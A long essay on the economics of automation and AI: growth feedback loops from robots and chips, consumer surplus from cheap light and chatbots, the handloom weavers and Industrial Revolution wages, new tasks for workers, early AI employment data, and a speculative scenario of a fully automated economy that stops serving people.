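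Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, reaches a similar result with more detailed data. Official input-output tables record what each of 402 American industries bought from the others in 2017. Binder uses them to calculate how fast the economy could grow if machines did all the work and almost all output went into more machines. It would double in about one year, or in well under two years with construction delays included. If half of output went to people instead, doubling would take 20 months. Replacing fossil fuels with solar and nuclear power would lengthen the doubling time from about one year to nearly two.

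The agreement between the two is weaker support than it seems, because Forethought thanks Binder for suggesting its first method. Binder's calculation is still an advance because it includes the mines, power stations and steelworks that a factory depends on. It also assumes no new technology beyond the AI and robots.

Binder replies to the weak-links argument that people freed from automated tasks could move to the remaining ones. If only one task in 20 still needed people, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. This works for tasks that most people can learn quickly. It is less convincing for chip production, where the last task might be repairing a lithography machine, and a million former drivers could not soon replace a few thousand specialists.

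If robots also became cheaper to build, growth would speed up. Forethought expects the robot stock to double between one and five times before its growth rate doubles. If it takes three doublings, and the first takes a year, the first three would take three years, the next three 18 months and the three after that nine months. The number of robots would rise 512-fold in little more than five years.

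Forethought suggests days or weeks as the fastest possible doubling time, because fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. These examples show that complex things can copy themselves quickly, but they are little evidence of how quickly machines could do it if they also had to make computer chips. The estimate of about a year is much better supported, though it also depends on robots that nobody has built yet.

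### Paying for more chips

AI companies already sell access to their models and spend part of the revenue on chips, which they use to train better models and serve more customers. This hardware loop works without self-replicating robots because people can be paid to do all the physical work.

The strength of this feedback depends on how much extra revenue the chips bring in. The threshold is again an elasticity of one, where 1 per cent more computing power raises a company's revenue by 1 per cent. If revenue rises by only half a per cent, and the company spends a fixed share of it on chips, growth slows unless chips become cheaper or investors provide more money.

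Todd estimates that the revenue of leading AI companies grew 4.7-fold in 2025. This suggests a much stronger loop, but better algorithms and wider adoption also contributed to that growth. Investors have also paid for much of the expansion. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement*, a sceptical essay, argues that they do so because they expect future profits, so companies must eventually get customers to use and pay for the models. Automating research does not remove this need, because training remains expensive.

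Companies also must order chips before they know their revenue. The essay quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that the company could go bankrupt if it bought computing power for tenfold growth and revenue grew only fivefold. Suppose a company with revenue of $10 billion expects $100 billion next year and commits $80 billion to computing. If revenue reaches only $50 billion, it is $30 billion short before paying any staff. A cautious company will therefore order fewer chips than its forecast justifies, which slows the loop even when the forecast is right.

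Factory capacity also limits how many chips AI companies can buy. If they doubled their spending while chip production rose by only 20 per cent, the average price would rise by two-thirds. The higher price would encourage manufacturers to build more plants, but until those plants opened, most of the extra spending would go towards higher prices instead of more computing power.

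## What past automation did to the value of goods for buyers

Automation usually makes goods cheaper, but a lower price doesn't mean that the goods are worth less to buyers. Some people conclude that it does because they confuse price with worth. The price is roughly what the last unit is worth to a buyer, and the earlier units may be worth far more. Tap water costs very little because people have so much of it, yet nobody would willingly give up the first few litres a day.

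Suppose a household with a budget of £100 a week would pay £10 for one hour of evening light, £9 for a second hour, and so on down to £1 for a tenth. It buys every hour that is worth at least the price. Because the budget is £100, the spending column also shows the percentage of the budget spent on light.

| Price of an hour | Hours bought | Spending | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| £8 | 3 | £24 | £3 |
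| £5 | 6 | £30 | £15 |
| £1 | 10 | £10 | £45 |
| 10p | 10 | £1 | £54 |

Spending rises at first, because the household buys much more light, and then falls to 1 per cent of the budget. The surplus grows at every step. But the last price cut, the largest in percentage terms, adds only £9, because the household already has all the light it wants.

### The price of light

In the 1990s, the Yale economist William Nordhaus set out to measure how much cheaper light had become. A fire, a candle and a bulb all provide light, so its price can be compared across them. The BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters* describes how Nordhaus burned 9 kilograms of wood and recorded the firelight with a light meter. The fire lasted three hours, while an eggcupful of sesame oil in a Roman lamp burned all day and more brightly.

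Nordhaus combined such measurements with wages and fuel costs to find how long people had to work for a given amount of light, measured in lumen-hours. A candle gives about 13 lumens, so it takes about 77 hours to produce 1,000 lumen-hours, which a modern bulb produces in about an hour. The table uses figures from Human Progress' *Lighting costs near nothing now*, except for the Babylon figure, which comes from Nautilus' *Drowning in Light* (2014). The Babylon figure is for an hour of light from a 75-watt bulb, a slightly larger amount.

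| Period | Work needed for about 1,000 lumen-hours |
|---|---|
| Prehistory (wood fire) | 58 hours |
| Babylon (lamp oil) | 41 hours |
| 1800 | 5.4 hours |
| 1900 | 13 minutes |
| 1992 (compact fluorescent bulb) | less than half a second |

Light became about 11 times cheaper between prehistory and 1800, and about 45,000 times cheaper in the two centuries after that.

Ordinary price statistics missed most of this because they tracked the prices of candles, gas or electricity rather than the price of light. According to Fouquet's *Consumer Surplus from Energy Transitions*, a typical gas lamp of the late 1820s produced 130 lumen-hours from each kilowatt-hour of gas, and an improved lamp of 1916 produced 870. If the price of gas had stayed the same, light would have become 85 per cent cheaper while an index of fuel prices showed no change. Fouquet reports that, in Nordhaus's work, fuel prices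 understated the fall in the price of light by a factor of 25 to 750, depending on the method.

British records show a similar gap. According to Visualizing Energy's *How the price of lighting decreased 12,000-fold in the United Kingdom*, fuel became ten times cheaper between 1300 and 2000, while lighting became nearly 1,400 times more efficient. Light is probably an extreme case, though. Bread has changed much less than lamps have, so the lighting figures don't show that official statistics have missed equally large gains in other goods.

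### What cheaper light was worth

Fouquet also estimated what buyers gained. Nobody today buys light in the tiny amounts that were normal in 1800, so historical prices, unlike current ones, show what the first few hours are worth. In 1830, some people paid £2,700 per million lumen-hours of gaslight, in the money of 2000. Fouquet took the prices people had paid when light was scarce, raised them in line with later growth in incomes, and used them to trace a demand curve for each year.

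British households spent about 2 per cent of national output on lighting in the nineteenth century and less than 1 per cent from the 1950s. Their consumer surplus from lighting, the value they got beyond what they paid, rose from 1 per cent of output in 1800, when they used candles, to 10 per cent in 1900 and 13 per cent in 1950. Cheap light let people work, study and meet friends after dark.

After 1950 the surplus fell as a share of output because most homes already had enough light, but it still rose in money terms. Income per person in mid-century was at most about £6,000 in 2000 prices, so a surplus of 13 per cent was under £800 per person. By 2010 the surplus was £1,300 per person.

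Some new technologies added much less surplus. The surplus from heating stayed between 6 and 8 per cent of output for most of two centuries because gas and electric heating mostly replaced coal fires that already kept people warm. Buses did little more than replace trains. In transport, 80 per cent of the surplus comes from the first tenth of the distance people travel. These results depend on how Fouquet adjusted old prices for rising incomes, and Fouquet advises trusting the trends more than the figure for any one year. The only comparable study offers some support, putting the surplus from cars in 1923 at 1.8 per cent of output, close to Fouquet's 1.6 per cent.

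### How much innovators keep

Buyers gain from cheaper production only if firms pass the savings on. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), Nordhaus compared profits with productivity growth in US business outside farming from 1948 to 2001. He estimated that innovators at first kept about 7 per cent of the savings from an innovation as Schumpeterian profits, which are profits beyond the normal return on investment. He judged that competition then eroded this share by about 20 per cent a year.

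Suppose an innovation saves £100 a year for ever, and future savings are discounted at 9 per cent a year. The savings are worth about £1,110 today. The innovator keeps £7 a year at first and less over time, which is worth only about £24 today, or 2.2 per cent of the total. Nordhaus's overall estimate is also 2.2 per cent, though *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) cites it as around 3 per cent.

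The estimate is an average, and some of the productivity growth behind it came from improvements that no firm could have owned. A company with a secure monopoly could keep much more. The data also end in 2001, before the largest internet companies came close to their present size.

### Food and computing

Food has followed the same course as light. According to Bureau of Labor Statistics surveys, American families spent more than 40 per cent of their budgets on food in 1901 and about 13 per cent a century later. The value of food to them did not fall by two-thirds along with its share of the budget. They would give up nearly everything else before food, so its value to them beyond what they pay is too large to measure sensibly.

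Computing is the most extreme modern case. An ordinary desktop computer has about a hundred million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, according to Jones, quoted in Conversable Economist. Yet information technology's share of US value added has stayed between about 3 and 4.5 per cent since 1985, according to a chart Jones presented in May 2026. Computers are everywhere, but their prices have fallen so fast that they earn a small share of income.

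Jones and Tonetti have a formula for this effect. In their model, the share of income that a task earns is proportional to

(output of the task ÷ total output)^((σ − 1)/σ)

If σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.5, the exponent is −1, so a task whose output doubles relative to total output earns half its previous share. If σ is 0.3, it earns a fifth. Computing has kept its small share only because firms continually gave computers new tasks.

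So buyers can benefit greatly from a good that earns a small share of income, though the small share doesn't prove that they do. Jones points out that people are not 100 million times more productive than they were in the early 1970s, because weak links limit what extra computing can achieve. The gains may also lie outside national output. Conversable Economist suggests that AI's contribution to health could matter more to people than its effect on growth.

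### Why concerts and nursing cost more

As machine-made goods have become cheaper, people have spent more of their income on services that machines have not made much more productive. William Baumol and William Bowen explained this in the 1960s with the example of live music. A Beethoven string quartet takes four players about as long to perform now as it did in his time. Musicians' pay has to rise roughly in line with pay elsewhere, or they would take other jobs, so a concert keeps getting more expensive relative to a machine-made shirt. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

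The name "cost disease" is misleading, because people can afford more of the services that become relatively expensive as well as more of the goods that become cheaper. Suppose 100 workers are divided equally between making shirts and performing concerts, and each produces one unit a week. Productivity in shirts then rises tenfold, while productivity in concerts stays the same. If people want equal numbers of shirts and concerts, 9 workers now make about 91 shirts and the other 91 perform 91 concerts. Each concert costs as much as ten shirts, so concerts take up 91 per cent of spending instead of half. Yet everyone has about 80 per cent more of both than before.

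American spending on health care rose from about 5 per cent of national output in 1960 to nearly 18 per cent in 2023. The cost disease explains part of the rise, and an ageing population and new treatments explain some of the rest. In either case, a rising share of spending shows where production has stayed difficult, and it is as poor a guide to a good's worth as the falling share spent on light.

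AI could change which services are hard to automate. If it could teach or diagnose as well as a person, those services might become as cheap as lighting, unless people cared who provided them.

### What users would accept to give up chatbots

Most people pay little or nothing for AI chatbots, so their spending is a poor measure of what the chatbots are worth to them. In July 2025 and March 2026, Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for a sum of money. Each person saw one amount, chosen at random from seven between $1 and $500. The share of people who refused each amount gives a demand curve, and the area under the curve is the average surplus.

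| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment needed per month | $98 | $124.50 |
| Median payment needed per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| Users aged 18 to 64 | 99 million | 115 million |
| Consumer surplus per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

The second total is about half a per cent of US national output and about 12 times the estimated $14.2 billion that leading AI companies earned from consumers worldwide in 2025. That comparison fits Nordhaus's finding that buyers receive most of the gain, but it leaves out the companies' sales to businesses.

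The median user would give up AI for a month for the price of a modest lunch, but the average valuation is far higher, at $124.50, because a minority of users value the tools very highly. About 12 per cent refused even $500. Counted at $500 each, they contribute $60 of the average, or nearly half, and their true valuations may be higher still.

Nobody in the survey had to go without AI, and people often answer hypothetical questions about money differently from real ones. Almost half of the respondents also used AI at work, so some of what they feared losing may have been time or earnings, which would already count elsewhere as income. The question also can't distinguish between a useful tool and a habit that is hard to break. Since these problems affected both surveys, the change between them is more reliable than the level.

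Even that change has slowed. *What is generative AI worth?* (Nguyen, 2026) estimates the surplus at $183 billion in July 2026, but the value per user had fallen slightly since March, so all of the growth over that period came from additional users.

### What machine production took away

Falling prices can hide a loss of quality. Tieman and colleagues found in *A Chemical Genetic Roadmap to Improved Tomato Flavor* (2017) that modern commercial tomatoes contain much less of many of the chemicals that give older varieties their flavour. Breeders had concentrated on yield and on firm fruit, which survives mechanical harvesting and long journeys. An index that counts a kilogram of tomatoes as the same good in every decade records the lower price but not the poorer taste. This is the opposite of the error with light, where the index missed an improvement.

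Automation can also reduce variety, at least for a time. Ford cut the price of its Model T from $850 in 1908 to under $300 by the mid-1920s, partly by making every car nearly the same, and from 1914 to 1925 it sold the car only in black. Competition then brought back some variety. Once most families who wanted a basic car had one, many buyers paid more for General Motors' colours and yearly models, and Ford stopped making the Model T in 1927.

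The cost disease can also raise the price of hand-made goods above what buyers will pay. Suppose a buyer values a hand-made chair at £60 and a factory chair at £25. At prices of £50 and £20, the hand-made chair is the better purchase, with a surplus of £10 against £5. If carpenters' pay rises with pay elsewhere and the hand-made chair goes up to £70, the buyer chooses the factory chair instead and loses £5 of surplus. The buyer's own income has probably risen too, which may make up for the loss. A family that could never have spent £50 on a chair can now buy the factory one for £20.

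### Paying for a human maker

Sometimes buyers want a good partly because a person made it. Jones expects that people may choose to keep valuing art, music and sport that involve other people, even if machines could supply them. Watches offer some evidence of this preference. A cheap quartz watch keeps better time than a mechanical one, yet mechanical watches account for most of the value of Swiss watch exports. But their prices also reflect brand and status, and machines make many of their parts.

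Experiments can isolate the effect of who or what made a product by changing only what people believe about its maker. In *The Handmade Effect* (2015), Fuchs, Schreier and van Osselaer found that people were more attracted to products described as handmade, partly because they saw them as made with love. The effect was stronger when they were choosing a gift for someone close to them. In *Bias against AI Art Can Enhance Perceptions of Human Creativity* (2023), Horton, White and Iyengar ran six experiments with nearly 3,000 people. Participants valued art less when it was labeled as made by AI, even if they could not tell it apart from human work. They also rated human art as more creative when they saw it beside AI art.

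People may pay as much for AI's work as for a person's, even when they say they value it less. Martin Abel and Reed Johnson had ChatGPT write a short story in the style of the novelist Jason Brown, and gave the first half to more than 650 people. They told half the readers that AI had written it and the other half that Brown had. Those who were told it was AI's judged the story more harshly, but they gave up just as much money and time to read the ending. Almost 40 per cent of participants later said they would have paid less for the story if AI had written it.

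One short story is a weak test, because readers may pay just to find out what happens. An original painting or a wedding present may be different, because its history is part of what the buyer wants. But even then, the premium depends on buyers knowing who made it. Half of Abel and Johnson's readers believed a false label, and sellers have a financial reason to pass off AI work as human.

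## What past automation did to the value of human work

The cheap cotton cloth of the Industrial Revolution clearly benefited buyers, but the people who had woven it by hand lost most of their income. Earlier machines had made those same weavers prosperous.

### The rise and fall of the handloom weavers

Machines transformed the spinning of cotton into yarn before they transformed the weaving of yarn into cloth. In the early eighteenth century, spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work, as Acemoglu and Johnson report in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024). It took 2,000 hours with the machines of 1780, and 300 with those of about 1795.

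Weaving was still done by hand, so it limited how much cloth could be made, and weavers' pay rose. In the 1780s and 1790s they reputedly earned 40 shillings for a four-day week. They worked at home, the trade was easy to learn, and many former spinners took it up. Then factory owners began to install power looms.

| Year | Handloom weavers | Cotton factory workers | Power looms |
|---|---|---|---|
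| 1806 | 184,000 | 90,000 | very few |
| 1813 | 212,000 | 107,000 | 2,400 |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 126,000 | 14,150 |
| 1833 | 213,000 | 208,000 | at least 100,000 |
| 1850 | 40,000 | 331,000 | – |
| 1862 | 3,000 | 452,000 | – |

A handloom weaver's average weekly wage fell from 240 old pence (£1) in 1806 to 99 in 1820 and 75 in 1830, while factory workers earned about 120 through 1820. A weaver's weekly income bought an average of 281 pounds of basic food around 1800, but 103 pounds by 1818–1825. The food figures come from a parliamentary inquiry that weavers had petitioned for, so witnesses had some reason to exaggerate, but people with no sympathy for the weavers described the same decline.

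The power loom can't explain all of the fall in handloom weavers' pay. Pay had already halved from its reputed peak by 1806, when nearly all weavers still worked by hand. If each of the 14,150 power looms of 1820 did the work of three handlooms, they replaced about 42,000 weavers. Between 1806 and 1820, 56,000 more people became handloom weavers. Until about 1820, newcomers to this easily learned trade may therefore have pushed pay down as much as the machines did. After that, the machines were the decisive cause. By the mid-1820s, one boy minding two power looms could weave up to 15 times as much as a weaver at home.

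By 1820 a handloom weaver earned a fifth less than a factory worker, yet the number of handloom weavers did not begin to fall until the 1830s. They had few other jobs to take, since power-loom weaving employed only about 11,000 people in 1820 and no other industry in Lancashire was booming. Some weavers also refused to give up their independence. The historian E. P. Thompson, whom Acemoglu and Johnson quote, described families who talked and sang while they worked around the loom at home, and ate when they chose. In the mills they would have worked long hours under close supervision, so wages alone understate what these families lost.

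The cotton industry employed more people in 1862 than in 1820. But factory owners often replaced skilled men with women and children, whom they could pay less and control more easily.

### Why Ricardo changed his mind

The economist David Ricardo at first expected machinery to benefit workers. In 1817 he rejected John Barton's argument that it could reduce the demand for labour, and in 1819 he told the House of Commons that it did not. In 1821 he added a chapter, "On Machinery", to the third edition of his *Principles of Political Economy*, announcing that his opinion had changed considerably. He wrote in a letter that year that if machinery could do all the work that labour does, there would be no demand for labour.

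Acemoglu and Johnson attribute Ricardo's change of mind to the weavers. He formed his early view when displaced spinners were finding well-paid work at the loom. He entered Parliament in 1819 and sat on a committee on poor relief just as weavers' earnings were collapsing. That August, troops in Manchester broke up a huge demonstration for political reform, which many weavers supported. This account is plausible but circumstantial, because nobody has found a statement by Ricardo that the weavers changed his mind. Other historians think he still expected higher productivity to raise the demand for labour in the long run.

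Wages depend on how much one more worker would add to output, and that amount can fall while average output per worker rises. Suppose ten workers with hand tools weave 100 pieces of cloth a week, and an eleventh would add eight. With new machines, the ten weave 300 pieces, but an eleventh would have no machine to run and would add only two. Output per worker has tripled, but if the price of cloth stays the same, the employer would offer the eleventh worker a quarter of the old wage.

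Automation can raise wages if it creates enough demand for work that machines don't do. Mechanical spinning raised weavers' wages because every pound of cheap yarn needed a weaver. The power loom had no such effect, because machines already did most of the spinning. Cheaper cloth also freed little money for families to spend on other things, since clothing was a small part of their budgets.

### Did British workers share in the growth?

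Allen (2009) argues in *Engels' pause* that, for decades, gains to workers in other trades did not make up for the weavers' losses. Between 1780 and 1840, British output per worker rose by 46 per cent, but the average real wage rose by only 12 per cent. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90 per cent and the real wage by 123 per cent. Allen named the first period after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English workers in 1845.

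| Period | Growth of output per worker, per year | Growth of real wage, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26% | 0.39% |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63% | 0.00% |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12% | 0.86% |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03% | 1.61% |

Allen estimates that labour's share of national income fell from about 60 per cent in the late eighteenth century to about half by the middle of the nineteenth, then recovered by 1900. Allen attributes both changes to the supply of capital. The new technology needed a lot of machinery, so the rate of profit doubled. Capitalists invested much of that profit, and once there was enough machinery, wages rose along with output.

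Historians dispute these figures, largely because they disagree about the price of bread. Gregory Clark suspected that loaves had got worse over time, so he estimated bread prices from the price of wheat. Allen used recorded prices for a standard loaf whose quality the law defined. Acemoglu and Johnson find Allen's method more convincing. Both series show stagnant real wages up to 1815, but between 1815 and 1851 Clark's rises by 51 per cent and Allen's by 25 per cent.

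Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, corrects Allen's comparison of real wages with output per worker. On Allen's own price index, real wages rose by 18 per cent between 1780 and 1840, and output per worker rose by 39 per cent rather than 46. Wages still lagged, but by 21 percentage points rather than 34. Clark's wage series rises by 46.5 per cent over the same period, which leaves no gap. In *Unreal wages?*, Humphries and Weisdorf use the pay of men on annual contracts and find a rise of 35 per cent. They argue that historians who multiply daily wages by an assumed number of days have underestimated how much people worked in the industrial period. If so, workers earned part of the increase by working more days.

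Crafts also disputes the fall in labour's share. If the price of cloth halves and a mill worker's weekly wage stays the same, the mill owner pays twice as much cloth for each week of work, but a worker who spends most of the wage on bread is hardly better off. Labour's share therefore depends on wages relative to the prices of what the country produced, not what workers bought. On this basis, Crafts finds that the share rose slightly, from 56 per cent in 1800 to 60 per cent in 1860, whereas Allen has it falling to 44 per cent. Profits took a growing share of income, but at the expense of landowners. Crafts concludes that economists who want a precedent for technology sharply reducing labour's share "must look elsewhere".

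Nearly everyone agrees that living standards rose slowly, whatever happened to labour's share. Crafts points to slow productivity growth and to population, which grew three times as fast between 1770 and 1820 as in the seventy years before. In earlier centuries, that much population growth would have cut real wages by about a quarter. Bouscasse and colleagues also attribute the stagnation to population growth. Acemoglu and Johnson put more weight on politics. Fewer than one man in ten could vote before 1832, workers had no legal right to bargain collectively, and factory owners informally agreed not to hire people who had left a neighbouring mill.

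If Allen is right, AI may cause wages to lag for decades, but they should catch up once investors have built enough of the new capital. If population growth caused the stagnation, machinery had less to do with it, though AI systems that could do any job would resemble a sudden increase in population.

### Displacement and new tasks

Many economists now describe the effect of technology on labour as a balance between displacement, in which machines take over existing tasks, and the creation of new tasks for people. Suppose an economy has ten tasks that earn equal shares of income, and people do six of them, so labour's share is 60 per cent. If machines take over one of those six, labour's share falls to 50 per cent. If three new tasks then appear and people do them all, people do eight of 13 tasks and their share rises to about 62 per cent. A single new task done by people would restore the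 share to 60 per cent if it made one of the machines' tasks obsolete.

New tasks are not guaranteed to arrive when workers need them. In Acemoglu and Johnson's account of Britain, they became important with the railways in the 1830s. They became widespread only after 1850, when a weaver who was 30 in 1810 would have been over 70, as industry began to need more people for design, repair and clerical work.

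The best evidence on how much new work has appeared comes from the United States. Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) estimate in *New Frontiers* that about 60 per cent of workers in 2018 held kinds of jobs that did not exist in 1940. They compared editions of the Census Bureau's index of job titles to see when each title first appeared, and linked the new titles to census records of who worked in which occupation. They also used patents to distinguish inventions that automate an occupation's work from those that extend what its workers can do.

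The workforce grew enormously after 1940, so the 60 per cent figure does not mean that machines destroyed 60 per cent of that year's jobs. The figure also depends on how finely the index divides work. Some new titles describe old jobs done with new tools, which Jones and Tonetti argue is true of most new work. "Data scientist", which American statistical agencies did not recognise before 2018, could count as a new occupation or as a statistician with a better computer. But even if a third of the new titles were only new names for old jobs, 40 per cent of workers would still be in new kinds of work.

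The type of new work has changed too. An earlier version of the study, Autor, Salomons and Seegmiller (2021), found that until about 1980 new work was mostly in middle-paid factory and office jobs, and that since then it has been mostly in highly paid professions and, to a lesser extent, low-paid services. A displaced machinist could often have learned one of the earlier new jobs, but many of the later ones required a degree or paid less.

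New kinds of work also seem worth more to workers than additional work of an existing kind. In *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026) find that new work creates new kinds of expertise, which earn a market premium. They think this partly explains why labour's share of income held up for so long.

### Two clerks and their computers

Computers took over much of the work of both accounting clerks and inventory clerks after 1980, but with opposite effects on pay (Autor and Thompson, *Beyond Job Displacement*).

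| Occupation | Change in wage | Change in employment |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | +39% | −32% |
| Inventory clerks | −13% | +175% |

Accounting software did the filing and simple arithmetic and left people with the difficult work of reconciling accounts and solving problems. Fewer people could do the remaining job, so it paid more. For inventory clerks, scanners and software did the hardest parts, such as tracking stock and calculating prices, and left mainly counting and shelving. More people could do that, so employment rose and pay fell.

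Autor and Thompson used data on 303 American occupations from 1980 to 2018. They measured the expertise a task requires by how specialised the vocabulary in its description is. When an occupation's required expertise rose by one standard deviation, its wages rose by 18 per cent. Counting how many of an occupation's tasks machines can do is therefore a poor way to forecast its pay.

However, a higher average wage does not mean that every worker got a raise. Some of the 39 per cent gain probably came from less skilled accounting clerks leaving the occupation. Multiplying the two columns gives total pay, which fell by about 5 per cent for accounting clerks and more than doubled for inventory clerks, even though their average wage fell. So it is not obvious which occupation gained more from computers.

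The theory fits the handloom weavers too. The power loom took over the skilled part of weaving and left work that a child could do. The theory also explains why people who lose by automation seldom gain from new work. Autor and Thompson observe that displaced factory workers rarely became computer programmers.

### The pace of change since 1880

If technology were already disrupting work faster than before, people should be moving between occupations faster too. Deming, Ong and Summers tested this in *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market* (2024) with a measure they call churn. They divided all American jobs into about 20 groups, calculated how much each group's share of employment changed over a decade, and added up the changes, counting rises and falls alike. Between 2012 and 2022, for example, sales jobs fell from 10.8 to 9.1 per cent of employment and business jobs rose from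 4.4 to 5.8 per cent, so these two groups added 3.1 points to churn.

Churn was highest between 1940 and 1970, when farm work was disappearing and office work was growing quickly. It was lowest between 1990 and 2017, when personal computers and the internet spread. In the 2010s, at the end of this calm period, a widely cited study warned that computers might soon replace nearly half of American jobs. Much earlier, a commission that President Johnson set up in 1964 had recommended a guaranteed minimum income to help workers through an expected wave of automation that didn't come.

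Even very large changes happened slowly. Farming employed more than 40 per cent of American workers in 1880 and about 3 per cent in 1970, a loss of roughly four percentage points per decade. At that pace, an occupation can shrink mostly because workers' children choose other jobs, and few workers have to retrain in middle age. The handloom weavers did not have this protection, because their pay collapsed before their numbers fell.

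Churn has since risen, and between 2010 and 2022 it was higher than in any period since the 1970s. Retail lost 850,000 sales jobs between 2013 and 2023, which Deming and colleagues link to online shops that use AI to recommend products and manage stock. But the pandemic also moved many people between occupations, and more change can accumulate in 12 years than in ten. The data also end too early to show much effect from chatbots. And churn doesn't measure changes within an occupation, so it would stay the same if every accountant kept the same job title but did entirely different work.

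### What employment data show about AI

The most detailed evidence so far is about young Americans. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) analysed monthly records from the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks language models could do. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the less exposed ones. Employment of these workers in the more exposed occupations is therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the less exposed ones (0.89/1.10 is about 0.81). The study found no comparable gap among experienced workers.

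The gap was 15 per cent in July 2025 and has since widened. It arose mainly because firms hired fewer young people, rather than because more of them left or lost their jobs. Base pay has hardly changed. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do a task for them, while employment is flat or rising in those where people mostly use it to help with their own work. This classification comes from Anthropic's data on how people use Claude. The difference by age may exist because AI can replace graduates' textbook knowledge, but not yet what experienced workers have learned on the job.

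A 19 per cent gap between exposed and unexposed occupations could arise without any young people being out of work. Suppose that each group of occupations employs 100 young people, and that ten who would have become programmers become nurses instead. The exposed occupations now employ 90 and the others 110, a gap of 18 per cent, but nobody is unemployed. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the sample was only about 2 per cent lower in June 2026 than in November 2022. But employment grew in every older group, by as much as 11 per cent, so young workers have fallen behind overall as well as in exposed occupations.

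Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they compare occupations that require similar education, and some of the trends began before ChatGPT. The gap is also larger in the ADP data, which over-represent large firms, than in national surveys. But it kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, and it remains when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations. A policy brief from SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, reports that other researchers have found similar effects on young workers' hiring in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. ChatGPT was released at the end of that year, so it could not have caused a decline that began earlier.

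The payroll records show no widespread job losses when workers of all ages are counted together. Total employment in the ADP sample grew by about 6 per cent between November 2022 and June 2026, and employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI grew by about 4 per cent. So far, AI looks like an ordinary new technology in its early years, but it would also look this way if it differed in kind and were being adopted slowly.

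### How long new tasks stay with people

New tasks have supported wages because people could do them more cheaply than machines could. If a machine is cheaper, a firm will use it for the new task from the start, and the task adds nothing to the demand for labour. The spinners who took up handloom weaving in the 1780s had only a few decades before machines took over that work too.

Suppose that every year new tasks replace the oldest 2 per cent of tasks, and that people do each new task for 30 years before a machine takes over. At any time, people then do 60 per cent of all tasks (2 × 30). If machines take over after five years instead, people do only 10 per cent, even though new tasks appear as fast as before. The record since 1940 is good evidence that technology keeps creating new tasks, but much weaker evidence about how long people will keep doing them.

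Autor and Thompson give a reason why new tasks could be automated sooner than in the past. Earlier computers followed explicit instructions, so a programmer had to understand a task well enough to write its rules. People could learn a new task by practice long before anyone could write those rules. AI systems can also learn from examples, which removes part of this advantage. They still need suitable examples, though, and many physical tasks remain difficult for robots. If AI could do every new task from the day it appeared, wages would depend on the price of computing power and the other conditions of full automation, however many new tasks there were.

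Current employment data aren't enough to determine how long people keep new tasks. The ADP records, for example, use a list of occupations from 2010, so they have no separate category for work that AI has created.

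## Whether a fully automated economy would still produce for people

Wages pay for most of what households buy, so the value of human work affects what firms produce. If machines did all the work, most people would need another source of income, and firms might have less reason to produce for them.

### From a battery company to a closed loop

Scott Alexander's *Ascended Economy?*, an openly speculative essay published on Slate Star Codex in 2016, describes the worry that a fully automated economy might stop producing for people. It begins with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor wants to improve people's lives, the workers want to support their families, the chief executive wants a yacht and the shareholders want a comfortable retirement. A mother buys one of the cars to take her child to football practice.

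The company then replaces the inventor with a program that optimises battery designs, the workers with robots and the chief executive with software. Each change makes financial sense. An investment fund run by an algorithm replaces the human shareholders. Finally, the company stops selling to people, and its batteries go into lorries that carry raw materials between factories. If every company did the same, automated banks would lend to automated companies that sold only to one another. Such an economy could dig mines, build railways and reach other planets, and it would show all the usual signs of growth without benefiting anyone.

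The last step is the hardest to explain because, although replacing a worker cuts costs, a company gains nothing by losing a customer. Alexander therefore imagines a closed loop in which one company turns steel into mining robots and another uses mining robots to produce steel, each accepting the other's product as payment. If a robot took 10 tonnes of steel to build and produced 12 tonnes before it wore out, the two companies could grow by a fifth with each generation of robots without selling anything to people.

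### Why firms should still lead back to people

Alexander then argues against this scenario. The first companies have to sell to people, because there is nobody else. Later companies can sell to those companies, and so on, but every chain of sales goes back to something a person wanted. Likewise, one fund may own another, but people put in the original money, which makes them "the stockholders of last resort". Nobody has a reason to finance the steel loop, so it could arise only by accident. Two pricing programs once pushed a textbook about the genetics of flies above $20 million by mistake, but they only changed a number, whereas a loop that used land and electricity would have to keep paying for them.

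The argument could fail if software itself came to own capital. Alexander considers a self-running charity for mathematical research and expects it to have little effect, because with 0.1 per cent of the money it would direct only 0.1 per cent of the economy. But that share could grow. Suppose all capital earns 20 per cent a year, people consume half of their returns, and a fund that belongs to nobody reinvests all of its returns. If the fund starts with 0.1 per cent of all capital, it will own more than people do after about 79 years. People would by then be nearly 2,000 times richer, so they would lose control of the economy without becoming poor. This could happen only if the law allowed a fund to have no beneficiaries who could demand payment.

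Small errors could also compound across many layers of firms. If each firm met 99 per cent of what its customer needed, 37 per cent of the original purpose would survive a hundred layers. At 95 per cent, less than 1 per cent would survive. Competition corrects much of this, since a firm that supplies the wrong thing loses its customers, but it doesn't correct errors that are profitable. For example, Alexander mentions a proposal to spend millions of dollars on floating platforms halfway between New York and London, which would let traders exploit tiny delays between the two markets but wouldn't clearly meet anyone's needs.

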